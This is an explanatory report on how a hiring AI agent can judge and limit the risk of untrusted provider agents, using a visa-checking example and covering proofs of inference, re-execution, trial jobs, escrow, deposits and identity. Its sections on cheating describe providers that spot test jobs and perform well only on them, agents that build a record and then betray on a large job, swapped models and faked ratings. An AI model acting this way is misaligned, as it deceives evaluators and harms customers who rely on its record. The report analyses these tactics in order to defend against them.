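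Some methods add less overhead by checking only part of the computation. *TensorCommitments* adds about 1% to the running time and caught 96% of the tampering in its tests, but it doesn't prove the whole answer is correct. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to every intermediate result in about six milliseconds, then reveals a sample for the customer to check. These spot checks suit a customer with many small jobs, since an operator that cheats regularly will probably get caught.

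When a model's parameters are secret, an operator can pass verification while running a different model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) shows that the operator can commit to parameters that look like a large model but need hardly any computation, and then produce valid proofs for those parameters. To prevent this, the model's developer, or an auditor who had seen the parameters, would have to publish the commitment.

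Allen and colleagues think proofs make most sense when an answer controls something valuable and rerunning the model would be too expensive. They cite Qiro, a lending project that uses proofs to show investors that the advertised model produced its credit scores. The case for proofs is weaker for a visa check. A proof could show that the right model read the application, but the operator needs the passport scan to run the model and can keep a copy.

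### Repeating the work

The third approach is to have somebody else run the same model on the same input. A typical scheme has four steps:

1. The provider posts its answer, along with commitments to its intermediate results.
2. Another computer repeats the job.
3. If the answers differ, the two sides compare intermediate results until they find the first step on which they disagree.
4. A referee recomputes that step and rejects the answer of whoever got it wrong.

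Two computers can run the same model and give different answers, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently and a tiny difference can change a word. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several sellers with the randomness turned off, and none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. *DiFR* (2025) has the provider and the checker use the same random numbers, and it tolerates small differences. Other systems make every computer calculate in exactly the same order, which is somewhat slower.

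A full repeat at least doubles the computing bill, so many schemes repeat a job only if somebody challenges the answer within a set period. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that the customer must wait for that period to end before the answer is final. The alternative is to repeat a random sample. If the travel agent's operator repeated 5% of jobs, computing costs would rise by about 5%, and a provider that cheated every time would be caught after about 20 jobs on average.

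Repetition is poorly suited to the visa check. The second computer needs the checker's software, which the firm may want to keep secret, and the traveller's documents, so two strangers would receive her passport scan instead of one. Repetition also works only if at least one of the computers is run honestly, so it fails if the same operator secretly runs both.

### The right model can still do bad work

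Even a perfect check of the model doesn't settle either of the traveller's two main worries. The first is whether the advice is right. In the audit by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google. The researchers suspect that the resellers had turned off or cut back the model's reasoning to save money. A visa checker could likewise run the model it advertises and still give wrong advice because its instructions contain last year's consular rules.

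The second worry is that the operator copied her passport. Proofs and repeated runs can't rule this out, because the operator can save the scan before it reaches the model. Secure hardware can help, but only if all the software that handles the scan runs inside the protected area and an inspector has confirmed that it doesn't store the scan or send it elsewhere. The attestation must therefore cover the program that receives the upload as well as the model.

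### Testing the skill directly

The most direct way to test a visa checker's accuracy is to give it applications with known answers. Some should contain a planted error, such as an expired bank statement. Others should be correct, because a checker that objected to everything would find every planted error.

The arithmetic is the same as for a record of completed jobs. If a provider fails a share *p* of its jobs at random, the chance that it passes *n* trial jobs is

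(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A provider that fails 5% of jobs would pass 20 trials with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To rule out that failure rate at 95% confidence, the customer needs 0.95ⁿ to be no more than 0.05, which means

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

or 59 trials without a failure. If the provider makes one mistake, the customer needs 93 trials with no others.

At two dollars each, 59 trials cost $118. No traveller would pay that to choose a two-dollar service, but a registry could run the trials once and share the result with thousands of customers. Some bad providers would still pass. If 100 checkers with a 5% failure rate went through the trials, about five would pass.

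The trials also have to resemble the real jobs. If all of a checker's mistakes concern student visas, 59 tourist applications will not reveal any of them. The registry would have to repeat the trials after a major update to the checker.

Public benchmark scores are free, but they usually describe a model rather than the agent built on it. They can also hide important differences between models. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that one reseller seemed to be using in its place. The two models scored 44.6% and 42.9% on a set of difficult science questions, but 14.4% and 3.3% on a mathematics competition. A good score in general science is weak evidence that an agent can read a bank statement.

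Paid sample work is closer to the real job. The travel agent could ask three checkers to review an old application that a consulate has decided, with the names and passport number changed. The agent pays the normal price, so the checkers have no obvious reason to treat the work as a test. One sample can expose an incompetent checker, but by the arithmetic above it can't distinguish a good checker from one that fails 5% of the time.

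### When the provider spots the test

An operator can save its best model for inspections only if it can recognise them. It might look for questions from public benchmarks, a burst of similar applications, or payments from a registry's known wallet. If it recognised half the trials and handled those perfectly, a checker that failed 5% of ordinary jobs would fail only 2.5% of trials. The registry would then need 119 clean trials instead of 59, and no number would be enough if the operator recognised every trial.

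Trials should come from ordinary-looking accounts and arrive one at a time, mixed in with real work. They also have to continue after a customer hires the provider. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend repeating a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests, because resellers can change models at any time. A registry that publishes its results, perhaps in ERC-8004's Validation Registry, should keep the test applications secret and replace them regularly.

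Trial jobs can occasionally catch data theft as well. The registry can put a new email address in each invented application and use it nowhere else. If a stranger later writes to that address, somebody has leaked the application. A lack of email doesn't prove that the operator is honest, because the operator may have sold only the passport scans.

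## How a hiring agent can combine the evidence and limit its losses

Even after the travel agent has looked up a visa checker's domain, ratings and trial results, it can't be certain that the operator is honest, so it has to decide whether the job is worth the remaining risk. It can reduce that risk by gathering better evidence, which makes it less likely to hire a thief, and by agreeing to terms that limit how much a thief could take.

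### A rule for one job

Suppose, using invented figures, that a thorough visa check costs $20 and good advice is worth $100 to the traveller. An honest provider always gives good advice. A dishonest one gives nothing useful and sells her documents, which costs her $1,000. Nine percent of the candidates are dishonest. This happens to match the share of public Agent Cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues' annotators distrusted, but nobody knows the real share of dishonest providers.

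An honest provider brings a gain of 100 − 20 = $80, and a dishonest one a loss of 20 + 1,000 = $1,020. If *q* is the chance that the provider is dishonest, the expected gain is

80(1 − *q*) − 1,020*q* = 80 − 1,100*q*.

Hiring pays only if *q* is below 80/1,100, or about 7.3%. At 9%, the travel agent would lose $19 per job on average, so it should turn down a candidate it knows nothing about, even though 91% of candidates are honest. For a job worth *V*, with a fee *F* and a possible loss *L*, the limit on *q* is (*V* − *F*)/(*V* + *L*).

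Now suppose there is a check that 95% of honest providers and 10% of dishonest ones pass. For a provider that passes, the chance of dishonesty falls to

(0.09 × 0.10)/(0.09 × 0.10 + 0.91 × 0.95) ≈ 1.0%.

The travel agent could instead reduce the possible loss. If a dishonest provider could cost the traveller only $200 on top of the fee, the expected gain would be 80 − 300*q*, and hiring would be worthwhile as long as *q* was below about 27%.

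| What the travel agent knows | Chance of dishonesty | Expected gain, $1,000 at risk | Expected gain, $200 at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 9% | −$19 | $53 |
| the provider has a rating that anyone can get | 9% | −$19 | $53 |
| the provider passed the check | 1.0% | $69 | $77 |

Limiting the loss also makes checks less valuable. With one candidate and $1,000 at risk, the check is worth up to $60, because the travel agent wouldn't hire without it. With $200 at risk, the check is worth only about $14.

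The rule doesn't account for honest mistakes. If one honest check in ten were worthless, the limit would drop from 7.3% to about 6.4%. A larger possible loss would lower it much more. With $10,000 at risk, *q* would have to be below 0.8%, and even a provider that had passed the check would be too risky.

### Evidence that a cheat can copy

The check is useful because dishonest providers pass it only about a tenth as often as honest ones. If 95% of both groups could get a five-star average, the same formula would give 9% again. Even a rating that took an honest provider a year to earn can't distinguish it from dishonest ones if they can fake the same average for 51 cents, as they can on ERC-8004's Base registry.

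A good check can become less useful as more buyers rely on it, because passing becomes more profitable and dishonest providers will work harder to pass. In the example, passing the check no longer justifies hiring a provider once about 75% of dishonest providers can pass it.

The hiring agent also has to choose checks that can detect the fault it is worried about. Trial jobs with planted errors can expose an incompetent visa checker, but a skilled one that intends to steal would do as well on them as an honest expert.

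Two checks are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. A second, independent check with the same pass rates would reduce *q* from 1% to about 0.1%. If the same dishonest providers passed both, *q* would stay at 1%. For instance, a thief who hijacks a domain may obtain both a web certificate and an ANS registration. An operator that hires its own agent can fake the agent's ratings and job count together.

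### Sending less information

The surest way to prevent a leak is not to send the data. A visa checker may need the passport's expiry date and the balance on a bank statement, but probably not the passport number, the photograph or the account number. The travel agent can black out those details or send only the facts the checker needs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, similarly points out that jobs needing little background information are easier to give to less trusted agents.

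A hiring agent can use this protection today without the provider's cooperation, and it works against a thief whom nobody suspects. It fails when the job depends on the sensitive part, for example when the checker has to judge whether a damaged passport is still acceptable.

Once the scan has left the travel agent, nobody can reliably get it back. The vendor Atsign, in a comment on NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post about agent identity, says its system can revoke access to data already delivered. That may work while the recipient uses software that obeys the revocation, but a dishonest operator could already have photographed the screen.

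### Narrow permissions

Some jobs require access to an account, for example to fetch a bank statement. The quickest way to grant access is to give the provider a password or a permanent key, but NIST warns that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that when agents share a person's password, the records no longer show who acted.

A safer grant might let the provider read one month's statement for the next ten minutes. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving a program access to an account, supports short-lived, narrow permissions. For purchases, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, records the customer's authorisation in a signed mandate, which can include a spending limit. The agent doesn't handle the card details.

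A visa checker may pass part of the job to a translation agent. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the checker should be able to pass on only the access needed for the translation, and that a sudden drop in an agent's reputation should cancel its permissions all along the chain. These rules would limit accidents and break-ins, but they can't control what a provider does with a statement it was allowed to read.

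The travel agent would do better to ask for the traveller's approval only before steps she can't undo, such as sending the scan, than to ask about every request. NIST expects people who get too many prompts to start approving them without reading them.

### Small first jobs

A hiring agent can also start a new provider on jobs where little can go wrong. Tomašev and colleagues call the general approach graduated authority. Agents that have earned little trust are limited to small transactions and must accept oversight, and they gain more freedom as their record improves.

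A dishonest agent can exploit this by doing small jobs well and then stealing on the first large one. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) calls this tactic last-mile betrayal. An agent can also build a good record by accepting only easy work.

The limit should therefore depend on both how many jobs the provider has done and how much future business it would lose by cheating. If a visa checker expects to earn another $200 from this travel agent but could sell the documents from one job for $1,000, even a perfect record on small jobs is little reassurance.

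Each hiring agent can set such limits by itself, but they don't stop a cheat from taking a little from many buyers at once. AgentValve would limit the combined amount, though only for payments.

### Escrow depends on a judge

Marketplaces such as Virtuals and OKX AI already hold payments in escrow. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for escrow on blockchains, in which only an evaluator can mark submitted work as completed.

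Escrow does little for the traveller in the example, because nearly all of her loss comes from the leaked documents. If she always got her $20 back from a dishonest provider, the expected gain would be 80 − 1,080*q*, and the limit would rise only from 7.3% to 7.4%. Escrow is much more useful when the fee is the main thing at risk, as with a large translation of a public document.

It also needs a competent and honest evaluator. As CryptoSlate points out, ERC-8183 by itself doesn't establish whether the evaluator is trustworthy or provide a way to settle disputes. A biased evaluator could release the fee for bad advice or deny an honest firm its pay. For a visa check, the best evidence is the consulate's decision, so the provider might have to wait weeks for a fee of two or twenty dollars.

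Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, plans to build a system for settling AI-agent payment disputes. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* reported in October 2026 that the system would combine AI jurors or arbitrators with human arbitrators. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, did not describe it as already operating.

### Deposits for broken promises

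A deposit can cover more than the fee. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a working prototype:

1. The provider makes a promise that a program can check, such as sending email only to listed addresses, and locks up money to back it.
2. Software around the agent's language model records each tool the agent uses and each approval it receives. After every entry, the software sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the record so far.
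3. A customer who suspects a violation files a claim and puts down a bond.
4. The provider has three days to give the record to an independent verifier, which compares it with the fingerprints and tests the promise.
5. If the verifier finds a violation, or the record is missing or altered, the customer receives the payout and gets the bond back. Otherwise, the provider keeps the bond.

On three sets of test tasks, the system found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one when agents recorded approvals and other security details in ordinary prose, and in 79.8% when they used fixed fields. The false-positive rates were 6.7% with prose and 7.4% with fixed fields, which would be a serious problem if customers filed claims routinely. If agents broke a promise in 5% of runs and customers challenged every run, about two thirds of the payouts under the prose version would go to customers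 with no valid claim.

The detection rate also affects the hiring decision. An $800 payout after every theft would reduce the traveller's $1,000 loss to $200 and raise the limit on *q* to about 27%. If she could prove only 63.6% of thefts, the limit would be about 13.5%. The deposit might also lower *q* by deterring cheats who expect to lose more than they steal.

One reserve covers all of a provider's customers. In an example by Hua and colleagues, the reserve holds 1 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and each payout is 0.1 ETH, so it can pay ten claims. If a bad update harmed 1,000 customers, most would have to wait until the provider added money, which it might never do.

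Hua and colleagues assume the provider has installed the recording software correctly, and this is the most serious gap for the traveller. An operator that copies passport scans directly from its own server would leave no trace in the agent's record.

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents Recourse, a prototype deposit system that covers only damage the two sides can define and measure in advance. If an agent deletes too much from a database, for instance, Recourse first restores a saved copy, then pays for the remaining loss from the deposit. It excludes data leaks and irreversible transfers, even if the contract names a maximum payout, because nobody can credibly measure the harm in advance.

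In a test on a database, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. An ordinary escrow service run by one company, using the same payout rule, did equally well. The blockchain would also prevent the operator from refusing to pay, but this matters only if customers distrust the company holding the money. Allen and colleagues want blockchain's supporters to show measurable benefits over centralised payments for agents.

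Recourse also relies on outsiders to challenge false claims. A challenger wins the claimant's bond if right and loses a bond of its own if wrong. With equal bonds of *b* and an inspection cost of *c*, challenging pays only if the chance that the claim is false exceeds

(1 + *c*/*b*)/2.

If the bonds are $2 and an inspection costs $1, the challenger has to be more than 75% sure. Small claims may therefore go unchecked.

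### Insurance and the law

In Hua and colleagues' design, each provider pays claims from its own deposit. They call this insurance, but ordinary insurance spreads losses over many customers. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a scheme closer to ordinary insurance. An underwriter reviews a job before it starts and may require the provider to put up collateral, and a covered failure, such as an unauthorised transfer, can lead to a payout.

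Insurance can't make a job worthwhile if the expected loss exceeds the job's value. At a *q* of 9%, the expected loss from a leak is $90 per job, so even an insurer with no expenses would have to charge more than the $80 an honest check is worth after the fee. For a provider that had passed the check, the premium could be about $10, which the traveller would pay to avoid a small chance of losing $1,000. An insurer could add more value by testing providers itself and spreading the cost across thousands of customers.

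She might instead try to recover the loss from the provider's operator, but contracts can make this difficult. Hua and colleagues cite 2025 business terms from OpenAI and Anthropic that cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. If the visa firm had a similar cap and a court enforced it, a customer who had made one $20 purchase could recover at most $20. The provider may also hold the only logs that would prove her case.

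A customer can often sue an agent's operator, provided she can find it and it has money. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues for automatic escrow because nobody can sue the agent itself, but automatic escrow provides no way to value a loss such as a stolen passport.

The available remedies also depend on where the hiring takes place. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems run by one organisation, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A marketplace can require a deposit on entry and hear complaints, but on the open internet a hiring agent may have no one to complain to.

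### Identity, track record or limits first

People who work on these systems disagree about which kind of trust should come first. NIST argues for identity. It says each agent should have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or organisation that operates it, because otherwise nobody can tell who acted or hold them responsible. Vint Cerf supports DNSid for a similar reason, since he thinks the web should be able to show who is behind an agent. Identity also supports most of the other protections, because ratings have to be attached to someone and a court case needs a defendant.

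Critics reply that a known agent may still be a bad choice. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) argues that the new identity systems will show who a visitor is, but not whether to let it in. TechRadar's *From crawlers to AI agents* recommends that websites judge visitors continuously by their behaviour and context. One reader of NIST's post adds that an agent can change tools or pass work to another agent after it gets permission, so every identity can be valid even when the work no longer matches what the customer authorised.

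This criticism is right about identity, but intent is hard to use as a test for hiring. A website can watch a visitor's requests and block the visitor when the requests become suspicious. But a visa checker that plans to sell passport scans can behave exactly like an honest one until it has them, and the travel agent can't see the sale.

Others put track record first, because customers care about conduct. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* points out that web certificates verify domains but not how their owners behave. Tomašev and colleagues describe trust and reputation as the foundation of large-scale delegation, since a hiring agent can supervise a provider less if it has a good history. But a reliable history is hard to get. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* also found that ERC-8004's ratings were unusable as a measure of trust.

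The remaining camp would limit what any hired agent can do, whoever runs it. In comments to NIST, the identity company SpruceID argues that strict limits contain the damage even when an attacker manipulates an agent. A great advantage of this approach is that the hiring agent doesn't need to work out who is dishonest. But a tightly restricted agent can do less, and limits can't prevent misuse of information that the job requires.

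### Six kinds of trust

Hu and Rong compared six ways to establish trust between agents and concluded that none is enough alone.

| Their name | What the trust rests on | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | the agent's own description | Agent Card | nobody has verified it |
| Brief | a signed credential | web certificate | can outlast the good behaviour it certifies |
| Reputation | feedback on past work | customer ratings | fake reviewers; slow to show a change |
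| Proof | cryptographic or hardware evidence | attestation | can prove that a harmful program ran correctly |
| Stake | money the provider can lose | deposit | fails if cheating pays more or goes undetected |
| Constraint | technical limits on the agent | narrow permissions | can make the agent less useful |

One recommended approach is to start with no trust and add only what the job needs. An agent's self-description and credentials are enough for harmless, read-only work. Small, reversible payments call for signed instructions, narrow permissions and perhaps a small deposit. High-stakes jobs require proofs and deposits matched to the worst possible loss, and life-critical jobs also need human approval and insurance from the organisation responsible. For high-stakes and life-critical jobs, a good reputation can influence the ranking of providers but can't replace the other protections.

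This framework is sensible because it is based on potential harm. A hiring agent could mistake a $20 visa check for a small, reversible purchase, but the passport scan makes it a high-stakes job. Hu and Rong also advise hiring agents to reassess a provider after a new model or a change of owner, which would help against operators that earn trust and then switch software.

Hu and Rong compare designs without testing them, and they rely heavily on proofs and deposits for dangerous jobs. Researchers have since forged hardware attestations, and neither a proof nor a deposit reliably reveals that an operator has copied a file. For the visa check, limits therefore deserve more weight than Hu and Rong give them.

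The camps disagree less than they seem to, because they address different parts of the hiring rule. A track record can lower *q*, and limits lower the possible loss. Identity can do both, because it makes a record harder to abandon and gives an injured customer someone to sue. The best order for the three therefore depends on the job.

For the visa check, the travel agent should first remove every detail the checker doesn't need, then estimate the loss if the rest leaked. That gives the highest *q* it can accept. It can then consider only providers whose operators it can identify, and choose among them using trials and a record of real jobs. If none is safe enough, it can check the papers itself, which keeps the passport scan private but gives a less expert answer.
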